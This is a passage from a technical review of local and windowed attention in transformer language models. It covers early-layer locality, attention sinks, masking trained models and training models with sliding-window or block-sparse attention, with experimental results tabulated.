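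The similarity is the cosine between the two vectors after the average residual stream over all tokens is subtracted from each. Without this subtraction, a large component shared by all tokens would make any two vectors look similar. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) are almost parallel, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions.

With five tokens of context, the similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones. It declined gradually from layer 0 to layer 10, then levelled off and rose in the final layer. Even in the early layers it was below 1, and with ten tokens it was usually not close to 1, so some information from more distant text reaches the early layers. The researchers call this a soft specialisation.

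The first layer already adds a substantial amount of information from the preceding few tokens. In the one-token condition, which keeps only the current token and a start token, the residual stream's similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even after layer 0. This is evidence against the explanation that the residual stream stays similar simply because each layer adds only a little to the current token's vector.

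The average also hides large differences between types of token. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, the similarity was extremely high for tokens made of letters, excluding a list of common words. This group includes word fragments and less common whole words. The similarity was noticeably lower for common words such as "of" and "the", and lowest for punctuation.

Detokenisation could explain this order. The model can't do much with a fragment until it has combined it with its neighbours, while a comma already has a fairly clear function and can collect distant information at once. Commas sometimes summarise the sentiment of a clause, which may be longer than ten tokens. Sinks could also explain part of the result. Early full stops and line breaks sometimes become sinks, and shortening the text can turn an ordinary full stop into one. That would change the full stop's vector greatly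 even if the layer had used no distant information.

One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same curves, arguing that early layers process both near and distant tokens and that the curves give no evidence of different layers specialising in different ranges. With ten tokens of context, similarity falls mostly in the early layers, which suggests that most of the information from further back arrives there. The one-token and five-token curves also fall most steeply in those layers. The researchers replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, and that they had claimed that early layers draw less on text 100 tokens back.

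The objection is reasonable because the height and slope of a curve measure different things. A high similarity after layer 0 means that little distant information has arrived by then, while a steep fall over the next ten layers means that it is arriving in those layers. The results fit a mostly local first layer followed by several layers that bring in wider context. They do not support a long local stage that ends before distant attention begins.

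Heads like the six in GPT-2 could account for some of the early difference. A kernel that falls by a factor of e every 50 tokens puts only 18% of its weight on the last ten tokens. Removing everything else would change such a head's output considerably, even though its attention is still concentrated on the recent part of a long text. Testing with 50 or 100 tokens of context would help separate such attention from long-range attention, as would measuring each head's attention distance, which the commenter suggested.

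### Combining neighbours or comparing them

Two tokens can have a high attention score without being similar. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) used the weights of GPT-2 small to calculate how strongly each first-layer head links any two tokens, ignoring their positions.

Head 7, which has a local kernel, gives high scores to tokens that often occur with the current one. When the current token is "iens", the two highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary are "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens" with it. For "Jackson", the highest-scoring tokens include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The query-key matrix has learned these pairings, which do not require the tokens to have similar embeddings. Head 1, a duplicate-token head, instead gives its highest scores to tokens identical to the current one.

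Kamoda and colleagues then checked how well each head's scores pick out pairs of tokens that often occur next to each other in web text, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Head 7 reached 0.88, while the duplicate-token heads 1 and 5 reached 0.40 and 0.29. Heads that match identical tokens are therefore poorly suited to joining the pieces of a word, which usually differ.

Heads with broad kernels can also show a preference for common pairs. Two of them, heads 11 and 6, scored 0.81 and 0.79, while the local heads 4 and 3 scored only 0.69 and 0.63. Joining a word takes a preference for both the right token and the right position, and these two preferences vary separately between heads.

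"Local similarity computation" therefore poorly describes most of what near-diagonal heads in language models are known to do. Detokenisation combines different tokens, previous-token heads copy the preceding token, whatever it is, and the 50-token circuit adds up recent words. Induction and duplicate-token heads do look for matches, but often between distant tokens. The early previous-token heads in GPT-2 that do compare nearby tokens with the current one give similar tokens lower scores.

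## Adding local masks to models trained with full attention

A local mask removes most of the computation that attention requires on long texts, and developers can add one to a trained model without changing its weights. In BERT, masks did more damage in the early layers than in the late ones, even though early layers seem a natural place to start because they contain a disproportionate number of previous-token heads. Large language models can still do short tasks with a window in every layer if the first few tokens stay visible, but they lose most of their ability to use text outside the window.

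### What a window saves

In a text of 32,768 tokens, a causal head scores about 537 million pairs of tokens. With a window of 1,024 tokens, it scores about 33 million, or 6% as many. The windowed head can also discard keys and values that fall outside the window as the model generates text, which saves memory. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, calculate that Llama-3-8B needs at least 137 GB to store the keys and values of a million tokens, more than an 80 GB graphics processor can hold.

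The hardware reduces these savings slightly. FlashAttention, a widely used program, computes attention one tile at a time so that the full matrix never has to fit in memory. With a block-sparse mask, it can skip a tile only if the tile contains no visible pairs. With tiles of 128 tokens, the first token of a query tile attends to itself and the 1,023 tokens before it, and the last token attends up to the end of the tile. The query tile therefore has to read nine tiles of keys, or 1,152 keys, which is 12.5% more than the 1,024-token window.

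The overhead is much larger for narrow bands. A window of five tokens still requires two tiles, or 256 keys, so it takes as much compute as a window of 129 tokens.

Masking only the early layers also saves little. Limiting the first four layers of a 32-layer model to the 1,024-token window would save less than 12% of the model's attention computation, because the other 28 layers would still score every pair. Large savings require masks in many layers or heads.

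### Masking BERT from the top and from the bottom

In *Breaking BERT*, Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno (2022) tested how well a trained model performs with very narrow attention masks. They took BERT-base, added a fixed mask to some of its 12 layers and trained it further on one of three tasks. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a sentence's sentiment is positive or negative (SST-2), and whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (MNLI).

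Their neighbour mask lets each token attend only to the tokens immediately before and after it, not to itself. The mask removes about 78% of the attention matrix on CoLA, where sentences average nine tokens, and 94% on MNLI, where inputs average 35.

Three other masks kept about the same number of links. One linked words connected in the sentence's grammatical structure, another linked words with similar meanings, and the third linked tokens at random. Brahma and colleagues added each mask either from the first layer upwards or from the second-to-last layer downwards, and never masked the last layer.

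Performance fell faster when they masked lower layers than when they masked the same number of upper layers. The neighbour mask generally did the least harm, and the random mask was most often the worst. Differences between the masks were surprisingly small, however, and the statistical evidence is weak:

- On CoLA, they ran each setting five times. With up to four upper layers masked, almost no mask differed significantly from full attention. Further down, the random mask became significantly worse, but when the masks reached the lowest layers, the results varied too much between runs to establish any difference.
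- When they masked CoLA models from the bottom up, only the neighbour mask showed significant differences, especially with three layers masked.
- On SST-2 and MNLI, they ran each setting only once.

The CoLA experiments cover 88 settings, so without a correction for multiple tests, about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

MNLI training also became unstable once the masks covered more than a few layers, and accuracy fell to what the model would get by always giving the most common answer. This shows that the further training failed, but not how much information the masks removed. A different learning rate or a longer training run might have given a different result.

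In a second experiment, Brahma and colleagues combined neighbour links with random links and with global tokens, which can attend to every position and receive attention from every position. Removing the neighbour links generally did the most harm. But on MNLI, a task that compares two sentences, models without global tokens performed at chance even when they had neighbour links.

In a third experiment, the model learned the width of each head's window during training, with a penalty for wide windows. In one MNLI model, the windows averaged 56% of the sentence length, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points across heads and layers, so the early layers did not end up with narrower windows than the late ones. Brahma and colleagues suggest that their way of representing the widths may have kept them so similar.

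### Why early layers can be local and still need distant tokens

BERT's first layer contains both a next-token head and some of the model's broadest heads, and a layer-wide mask affects them all. A mask that suits the next-token head cuts off nearly everything the broad heads attend to. This helps explain the result for BERT, even though six of its nine sharpest local heads are in the first third of the network. GPT-2's first layer has a similar mix of local and broad heads.

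Masks in early layers also affect more of the model. In a 12-layer model, a mask in layer 1 changes the input to 11 later layers, while a mask in layer 11 changes the input to only one. Further training can correct some of the damage, but each later layer has to adapt to vectors it did not receive during the original training.

Upper layers may tolerate local masks because they contribute little to these tasks. For these tasks, BERT makes its prediction from the vector of a single special token, so the final vectors of the other tokens matter only if that token attends to them. Brahma and colleagues suggest that developers could even remove some of the final layers. A layer's tolerance of a local mask is therefore weak evidence that its attention is local.

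These experiments provide little evidence about wider windows. The neighbour mask moves information by only one position per layer, so six masked layers can move it at most six positions. A window of 256 tokens would be far less restrictive, keeping more than 99% of the positional weight of the GPT-2 heads that summarise about 50 tokens. However, a duplicate-token head still couldn't attend to copies outside the window.

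### Keeping the first tokens visible

A large language model restricted to a plain window can fail completely once the first token leaves the window. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the 1,024 most recent tokens visible, perplexity was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, perplexity was 5.40.

A few tokens matter so much because softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 20% on recent ones. If the mask hides the first token, the weights on the recent tokens become five times as large. The value vector of an attention sink like this first token is often close to zero, so a head that added little to the residual stream now adds five times as much from the recent tokens. When this happens in most heads at once, the later layers get vectors unlike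 any they received in training.

The position of the first tokens matters much more than their content. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of the book with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60. They also renumbered the remaining tokens so that the distances between them stayed within the range the model had learned.

The damage from a plain window varies greatly between models. The table shows perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books when different numbers of initial tokens are kept. In total, 4,096 tokens are visible for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

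| Model | None | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Llama-2-7B benefits from keeping several initial tokens, while one is enough for the other three models. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models come to use several attention sinks when their training texts do not all begin with the same token.

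In Llama-2-7B, the last token of a 4,096-token text often put more than half of its attention on the first token, except in the first two layers. A plain window should therefore disturb the softmax much less in those two layers than in higher ones. But Xiao and colleagues removed the first tokens from all layers at once, so their experiment does not test this.

### Windows with sinks on short and long tasks

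*Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) added windows with four sink tokens to every layer of models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, without retraining. The main aim was to compare these windows with linear attention, which replaces the stored keys and values with a fixed-size summary. A 64-token window, for example, includes the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones.

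Even this window only slightly lowered the average score on six tests of knowledge and everyday reasoning, from 72.5% to 71.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 79.1% to 78.2% in Llama-3.1-70B, and from 80.1% to 79.8% in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The drops were small partly because many questions in five of the tests are only a few dozen tokens long, so the window hides little of them. The sixth test, MMLU, puts five worked examples before each question, and the three models lost between 2.8 and 5.7 points on it.

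The losses were much larger when the models had to write out a solution or use a long text. The next table gives percentage scores for GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and RULER (finding and combining information in long texts).

| Model and test | Full attention | Window of 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 50.8 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 41.9 | 49.2 |
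| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RULER | 98.9 | 2.2 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 75.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 25.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HumanEval | 64.0 | 12.8 | 28.7 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RULER | 98.6 | 4.0 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 22.7 |

With a window of 512 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same in mathematics and programming as it did with full attention. Its programming score was higher by two problems out of 164. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still lost more than a third of its score on each test, so a window that suits one model may be too narrow for another of similar size.

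On RULER, both models lost about three quarters of their score even with the widest window. Larger models also scored much lower, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct falling from 99.9% to 26.7%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on BABILong, which hides simple facts, such as where a person is, among passages from books. A 256-token window lowered accuracy on the first five tasks from 74% to 55% when no book text was added, and from 60% to 15% when the texts were 4,000 tokens long. Because the windows were applied to every layer in all these tests, the results do not show how much of the loss came from restricting the early layers.

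### Choosing which layers to mask

One way to limit the damage is to keep full attention in some layers. In *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the first half of the network unmasked and gradually narrow the attention window in the second half, which is the opposite of masking early layers because their attention looks local. They argue that the lower layers have already passed information from distant tokens to nearer ones, so the upper layers no longer need to read the whole text.

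In their method, the share of the text that a token can see in layer ℓ is approximately:

visible share = 0.7^((ℓ − s) / (N − s))

Here N is the number of layers and s is the layer where masking starts, halfway up the network. The sinks are never masked. In a 32-layer model, a token can attend to the whole text up to layer 16, the most recent 84% in layer 24 and just over 70% in the top layer. The mask removes only about 8% of token pairs on average across the network, so it is much milder than a fixed window of 1,024 tokens.

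Gao and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant window and a linearly narrowing one. All three started at the same layer and needed about the same computation. Perplexity was 7.74 with their schedule, 7.75 with the linear one and 7.81 with the constant window. On LongBench v2, a test of 503 questions about long texts, all three scored 33.2% when the models answered directly. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the scores were 35.0%, 34.8% and 34.6%.

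The largest of these gaps is about two questions, so the shape of the schedule hardly affected the answers, though it had a clearer effect on how much attention each window kept. Gao and colleagues compared each window with the best possible choice of the same number of tokens. Their schedule kept 0.0091 less attention than that choice, and the constant window kept 0.0169 less. None of the three schedules masked the lower half, so the comparison does not show whether early layers need full attention.

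In speech translation, Alastruey and colleagues chose a window for each layer by measuring how much each position contributed to the layer's output. They started at the main diagonal and widened the window until they had passed a run of sub-diagonals that covered a tenth of the sequence length and had average contributions below 0.01. They repeated this for 400 sentences and set the window to the average width plus one standard deviation.

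For English to German, the windows in layers 4 to 12 were 5 to 21 positions wide. The first three layers, which were the least local, kept full attention. At the average sequence length of 166 positions, the resulting encoder computes about 31% of the original attention matrix.

Translation quality did not change measurably. On BLEU, which compares a translation with a human reference, the model with windows scored 22.49 and the original 22.53, averaged over five training runs each. The differences for Spanish and Italian were just as small. But Alastruey and colleagues trained the model again with the windows in place, so it could adapt to them. Their result shows that measurements on a trained model can help researchers design its successor. It leaves open whether the original model would have translated as well with the same masks added and no retraining.

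### Choosing a mask for each head

Masking individual heads avoids the problem of layers that mix local and non-local heads. If two heads in a layer attend to neighbouring tokens, those two can have a local window while the others keep full attention.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MInference 1.0*, give each head of a language model one of three patterns:

- The A-shape keeps the first tokens and a band of recent ones.
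- The vertical-slash pattern keeps selected columns and sub-diagonals.
- The block-sparse pattern keeps selected tiles.

Each head's pattern is chosen in advance by testing which one best reproduces the head's output on an example text for the same amount of computation. The A-shape then stays fixed, but the method selects the lines or tiles of the other two patterns again for every prompt. For a vertical-slash head, it computes the attention of the last 64 tokens to the whole text and keeps the columns and sub-diagonals with the most weight. For a block-sparse head, it averages the queries and keys in blocks of 64 tokens and scores the averages against each other.

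The positions to keep have to be chosen for each prompt because the important ones change. In a text of about 128,000 tokens, the 4,096 most attended columns held 96.8% of Llama-3-8B's attention. When Jiang and colleagues used the same columns for a different prompt, those columns captured only 83.7%. With patterns chosen for each prompt, the model processed a million tokens in 3 minutes instead of 30, and its accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The method speeds up prompt processing but does not reduce the memory needed for keys and values.

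Later work has kept the same basic patterns. *MMInference* (2025) adapts them to models that process images and text, and adds a grid pattern. *VSPrefill* (2026) trains a small network to predict the columns and sub-diagonals, leaving the language model unchanged.

Fixed masks appear to work better in video models. Yehezkel, Yadin and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Text-to-Video Generation with Calibrated Sparse Attention*, found that the important attention tiles differed between layers and heads but were largely the same for different prompts. They ran 64 prompts through each model and kept a tile if it was important for at least half of them. This made video generation up to 1.58 times as fast with similar quality. A video has the same grid of positions whatever it shows, while the position of an important word in a text depends on the text.

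*DuoAttention* divides heads into only two groups. Retrieval heads keep full attention, and streaming heads see only the sinks and recent tokens. To sort them, Xiao, Tang and colleagues compute both versions of each head and mix the outputs:

output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × windowed attention

Training adjusts only the values of α, not the model's weights. The training texts contain ten random passkeys of 32 words each, which the model has to repeat at the end. One part of the training objective keeps the model's final vectors close to those of the original, and another pushes every α towards zero. A head keeps a high α only if replacing its full attention changes the final vectors. After training, heads with an α above a threshold become retrieval heads.

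A version of Llama-2-7B found facts in long texts about as well with full attention in only 25% of its heads as with full attention in all of them. A version of Llama-3-8B needed full attention in 50% of its heads, and then worked on texts of up to about a million tokens. In both models, the other heads attended only to the first 64 tokens and the 256 most recent ones.

Llama-3-8B may need more full attention because its heads share keys and values in groups of four, so a group has to keep the keys and values of distant tokens if any of its heads needs them. If a quarter of all heads needed distant tokens and were scattered at random, 68% of the groups would contain at least one such head.

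The choice of heads has a large effect on quality. Xiao, Tang and colleagues tested two ways of keeping half of the usual keys and values in Llama-3-70B. With full attention in half of the heads, the model solved 47.1% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 47.9% for the original. With sinks and a window in every head, it solved 5.6%.

In Mistral-7B, choosing heads by their attention weights also preserved passkey retrieval much less well than choosing them by their effect on the output. This agrees with the results of Ghaddar and colleagues for the smallest Qwen3 model.

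### Perplexity and retrieval

A local mask can cause a serious loss of information with little effect on perplexity, because perplexity averages over all tokens and most of them can be predicted from nearby text. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on a distant fact, and that a mask reduces the model's probability for each of these tokens from 90% to 0.005%. The average cross-entropy then rises by about 0.01 nats, which increases a perplexity of 5.40 to only about 5.45, even though the model now almost never predicts those tokens correctly.

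Xiao and colleagues found this kind of gap in their own method. With sinks and a window, perplexity stayed stable over texts of four million tokens. They also gave a version of Llama-2-7B a long stream of facts and asked about each one a fixed distance later. The table shows its percentage accuracy by number of visible tokens, counting the four sinks.

| Distance to the fact, in tokens | 2,048 visible | 4,096 visible | 8,192 visible | 16,384 visible |
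|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.80 | 84.60 | 81.15 | 77.65 |
| 1,840 | 75.30 | 77.15 | 76.40 | 73.80 |
| 2,300 | 0.00 | 61.60 | 50.10 | 40.50 |
| 4,600 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.75 | 46.90 |
| 9,200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.70 |
| 18,400 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy falls to zero once the fact is outside the window. In principle, information could travel one window per layer, so a 32-layer model with a 2,048-token window could reach back about 65,000 tokens. This model did not relay facts between windows because its training with full attention did not require it to, unlike training with windows from the start. The widest window also gave the lowest accuracy for nearby facts, so widening the window does not always help.

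The 2026 tests by Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues show a less abrupt decline, probably because the facts were at different distances from the question. With a 512-token window, Llama-3.1-8B found every fact in texts of about 500 tokens but only 19% to 23% in texts of about 4,000, compared with nearly 100% for full attention. These scores are slightly higher than the share of the longer texts that the window covers, which is about an eighth. This could mean that a little information travels beyond the window, or that more of the facts happened to be near the end.

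The same difference between average prediction and retrieval affects the choice of heads. Xiao, Tang and colleagues also trained their α values on ordinary text, with an objective covering every token. Because few tokens there depend on distant text, masking the heads that retrieve it added little to the training loss, and the resulting masks performed considerably worse than those based on passkeys.

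## Training models with local or block-sparse masks

A model trained with local masks from the start can adapt to them, for example by learning to pass information from one window to the next. Such models can match models with full attention on many tests, usually with some layers that still attend to the whole text. It is much less certain that the local layers should come first, because few experiments change only their position.

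### How far stacked windows reach

In a layer with a window of w tokens, each token attends to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it. Those tokens have already attended to their own windows in the layer below, so a second layer roughly doubles the reach. After L layers, information can come from about L × w tokens back. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that had 24 layers with 128-token windows, which gives a reach of 3,072 tokens. The model did poorly at finding facts in long texts.

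Even within that reach, the most distant tokens contribute little. Suppose each token attends evenly to itself and the two tokens before it in every layer, with no residual stream or feed-forward steps. After ten layers, the furthest token is 20 steps back. Only one path reaches it, going back two steps in every layer, so its share of the result is (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The token ten steps back has 8,953 paths and a share of 15%.

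The residual stream shortens the distances further, because every layer keeps the token's own vector. Suppose each layer of a 24-layer model takes half its output from the residual stream and half from an evenly weighted window of 128 tokens. The information at the top layer then comes from about 760 tokens back on average, and less than a thousandth of it comes from more than 1,500 tokens back.

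Trained heads can learn to attend to the far edge of the window, rather than evenly across it, and relay information from there. But the vectors of the tokens along the way must then store a fact before the model has processed the question that requires it, and those vectors also have other uses.

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *RATTENTION*, argue that L × w is therefore a poor guide to the window size a model needs. One of their models has 56 layers, 42 with a window of 512 tokens and the rest with full attention. The windowed layers alone can reach about 21,500 tokens, five times the length of the training texts. Yet the model solved 28.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while a model with full attention in every layer solved 34.2%.

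### Putting the local layers first

In *SPION*, Yoon, Han and Moon (2023) designed a different mask for each layer. They averaged the attention matrices of all heads in each layer of a 12-layer image encoder during the first round of further training on CIFAR-10. Layers 1 to 8 had large values along the diagonal, while layers 9 to 12 had them in columns. Yoon and colleagues argue that a single fixed mask for all layers would therefore miss important features.

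One proposed explanation for the diagonal is that the dot product tends to be larger when a patch is compared with itself. But position embeddings could also produce the diagonal, and averaging over heads can exaggerate it.

SPION makes its masks in three steps:

1. The model trains with full attention until the attention matrices stop changing much.
2. For each layer, the method slides a small diagonal filter over the attention matrix, which strengthens slanting lines, and averages the result over square tiles. A flood-fill algorithm, like the paint bucket in a drawing program, then spreads from tile to tile wherever the values are large enough and marks the tiles to keep.
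3. The model continues training with these block-sparse masks.

The test in the first step is crude because it compares only the overall size of successive attention matrices, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared weights. A previous-token head and a pure sink head both put a single weight of 1 in each row, so they have the same size, and a head could change from one to the other without affecting the result.

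Yoon and colleagues report that SPION trains up to 3.08 times as fast as earlier sparse transformers, with better results on classification tasks. But each mask follows the pattern its layer has already learned, so these results don't show what would happen if the early layers had broad attention and the late layers had bands.

Qin, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil in Linear Transformer*, come closer to such a test. Their aim was to improve linear attention, which replaces the exponential in the softmax with a product of transformed queries and keys:

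output for token i = φ(qᵢ) Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀvⱼ / φ(qᵢ) Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ

In linear attention, neither the sum over keys nor the sum over key-value products depends on the query, so the model can compute both once and reuse them for every token. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The drawback is that the attention weights are much less concentrated. Qin and colleagues found that linear attention spread over the whole sequence even in early layers, where ordinary attention stayed closer to the diagonal.

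In a first experiment, they replaced some of the linear-attention layers with full attention. Perplexity was 3.76 with full attention in the early layers and linear attention in the later ones, 3.90 with the order reversed, and 4.98 with linear attention throughout. They conclude that capturing local information helps most in the early layers.

The full-attention layers in this experiment had no window and could use distant tokens, so the result doesn't show that locality caused the gain. Most of the gain came from adding full attention, which lowered perplexity by more than 1 in either early or late layers. Moving it from late to early layers lowered perplexity by only 0.14, and sharp attention to distant tokens could explain that difference just as well as attention to neighbours could.

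Qin and colleagues' finished model, TransNormer, divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens in its early layers, and each token attends only within its own block. The later layers use an improved form of linear attention. The researchers tried several arrangements in 12-layer models trained to fill in missing words. The table shows perplexity for two versions of the model that compute attention with different functions.

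| Arrangement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention in all 12 layers | 4.23 | 4.48 |
| Blocks in the first 3 layers, then linear | 4.13 | 3.83 |
| Blocks in the first 6, then linear | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| Blocks in the first 9, then linear | 3.87 | 3.86 |
| Blocks in all 12 | 4.75 | 4.66 |
| Linear in the first 6, then blocks | 4.13 | 4.21 |
| Alternating, starting with blocks | 4.19 | 4.23 |
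| Alternating, starting with linear | 4.11 | 4.21 |

Local layers worked better in the first half than in the second, by 0.31 and 0.40. They also worked better there than when they alternated with linear layers, although Qin and colleagues don't make clear whether the two kinds alternated from layer to layer or within each layer. These results are direct evidence for putting local attention early, at least in a small model whose other layers use linear attention.

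Using blocks in all 12 layers gave a poor result because information can never cross block boundaries that are in the same places in every layer, however many layers the model has.

Perplexity in version 1 fell as the blocks grew, from 3.92 with blocks of 32 tokens to 3.82 with 64 and 3.72 with 128. If early layers benefited from ignoring distant tokens, small blocks should have done at least as well as large ones. The early layers seem to benefit from precise attention to as many tokens as possible, and when the amount of precise attention is limited, it is most useful on nearby tokens.

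Qin and colleagues trained a six-layer TransNormer to predict the next word, and it reached a test perplexity of 31.01, the same as full attention. This shows that early layers can do without distant tokens if later layers supply them, but not that early layers are the best ones to restrict when the other layers have full attention.

### Alternating local and full layers

Recent hybrid language models usually spread their local layers through the whole network. Google's open models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 mix sliding-window layers with full-attention layers. Wang and colleagues note that Gemma 2 has a window of 4,096 tokens, half the length of its training texts. According to Cabannes and colleagues, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have windows of only 128 tokens.

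A local layer stores fewer keys and values than a full layer only when the text is longer than its window, so a window of 4,096 tokens saves no memory on texts up to that length. Wang and colleagues calculate that a window of 1,024 tokens would save about 56% of the stored keys and values at a length of 4,096, because three quarters of the layers in their models are local and each would store only a quarter as much as a full layer.

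Their models repeat a pattern of three local layers followed by one full layer. The local layers use RoPE. The full layers have no positional encoding, so apart from the causal mask, they depend on the layers below for information about word order. This is a practical reason to start with local layers, but it doesn't require all of them to be near the bottom.

The table shows results for 3-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained on 2 trillion tokens, in texts of 4,096 tokens. The scores are percentages. The last column shows results with an added running summary of the tokens outside the window.

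| Test | Full attention | Window of 2,048 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine short tests | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 61.8 |
| MMLU, with five examples | 56.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| GSM8K, with eight examples | 34.2 | 29.5 | 32.9 | 28.0 | 33.7 |

The short tests show no difference, probably because most of their questions fit inside the window. The other two put worked examples before each question, and on those every windowed model scored lower than the full-attention model. GSM8K scores don't fall steadily as the window shrinks, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences. But a 12-billion-parameter model with a window of 2,048 tokens lost even more, falling from 53.0% to 49.5% on MMLU and from 30.3% to 24.3% on GSM8K.

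Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to the tokens that the local layers ignore. To restore some of that information, they add linear attention that covers only the text outside the window:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)ᵀvₜ

summary output = φ(qₜ) Sₜ₋w₋₁

The table S has a fixed size, and every token adds to it. Each token reads S as it was just before the token's window begins, so the summary in S and the window never cover the same tokens. The model rescales the two outputs and adds them. Both parts use the same queries, keys and values, so the summary needs no extra weights.

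This rough summary of distant text made up for most of the loss from narrow windows. With it and a window of 512 tokens, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 51.5% on MMLU and 29.6% on GSM8K, close to the scores with full attention. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on texts of 8,192 tokens, it scored slightly higher than full attention on both tests.

The window is still important. In an earlier test of a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the window and keeping only the linear attention lowered the MMLU score from 42.2% to 32.6%, although the average on the short tests did not change.

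Wang and colleagues always used the same ratio of local to full layers in the same repeating order, and left other ratios to future work. They showed that a model can work well with local layers at every depth, but didn't compare this arrangement with one that puts all the local layers first. TransNormer's advantage from early placement may not carry over to models with full attention, because full attention can pick out individual distant tokens in a way that linear attention can't.

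### Shorter windows and long-range memory

Cabannes and colleagues found that widening the attention window hurt a model's performance on distant facts. The model alternates windowed attention with xLSTM, a recurrent layer that keeps a running memory of fixed size. They trained versions with 1.4 billion parameters on texts of 16,000 tokens, with windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

They then tested how well each version could find facts hidden in texts of up to 131,000 tokens. A window of 128 tokens gave the highest average accuracy across all lengths and tasks. It was nearly twice as accurate as the 2,048-token window, a difference of 16 percentage points. On the simplest task at the greatest length, the versions with short windows found about 30% of the facts, while the version with the longest window found almost none.

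Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to what the layers learn during training. Most of the information that helps predict the next token lies within 2,048 tokens. With a wide window, the attention layers can find it precisely, so the recurrent layers learn to retain little. With a narrow window, the recurrent layers learn to retain more, and they can then handle texts much longer than those in training.

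To test this explanation, they trained a model with a window of either 128 or 2,048 tokens, chosen at random for each batch, and used only the long window for the last tenth of training. When tested with the long window, this model found distant facts about as well as the version that always had the short one. The harm therefore comes from always training with a long window, which the model learns to rely on, and not from the window itself.

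The table compares the three training methods on other tests. Cabannes and colleagues measured perplexity on computer code. Lower perplexity is better, while higher is better for the other scores.

| Test | Always 128 | Random | Always 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.551 | 2.502 | 2.523 |
| Average of short tests | 39.8 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| LongBench | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
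| BABILong | 4.7 | 9.4 | 7.3 |

The permanently short window scores lower than the long window on LongBench and BABILong, which require the model to understand or combine information, not just find it. The same was true when Cabannes and colleagues replaced xLSTM with Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent layer. All three methods score low, as one would expect from such small models, but the results don't support a general claim that short windows help models use long texts.

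The retrieval result also holds in models that include full-attention layers. When Cabannes and colleagues alternated windowed and full layers, training with wider windows again made the models worse at finding facts in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in their model with a running summary. On RULER at 32,000 tokens, eight times the training length, it scored 29.6% with a 512-token window and 20.8% with a 1,024-token window.

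These experiments suggest that a short window in training is useful partly because it changes the model, by preventing some layers from doing work that others need to learn. Attention maps provide a different reason for local masks, which is that a mask can follow an existing band so as to change the model as little as possible.

### Narrow windows need a sink

Windowed attention can also perform poorly for a reason unrelated to missing context. In *Sliding Window Recurrences for Sequence Models*, Secrieru, Brixi and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With a window of 128 tokens, perplexity was 5.12 higher than with full attention. When they kept the same window but added attention sinks and scaling to the windowed layers, perplexity was 0.05 lower than with full attention.

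The sink probably helps because it takes up attention that a head has no use for, as in models that get their windows after training. Surprisingly, training from scratch didn't solve this problem. However, Secrieru and colleagues report the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. They also note that the choice of software for windowed attention greatly affected the results.

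This makes comparisons of window sizes harder to interpret. Someone who tested only the first version would have concluded that these layers need far more than 128 tokens of context. Unless a layer's heads can switch off, a poor result with a narrow window isn't evidence that the layer needs distant tokens.

Secrieru and colleagues went on to replace the windows with something even more local. In each of their Phalanx layers, a running state takes in one token at a time:

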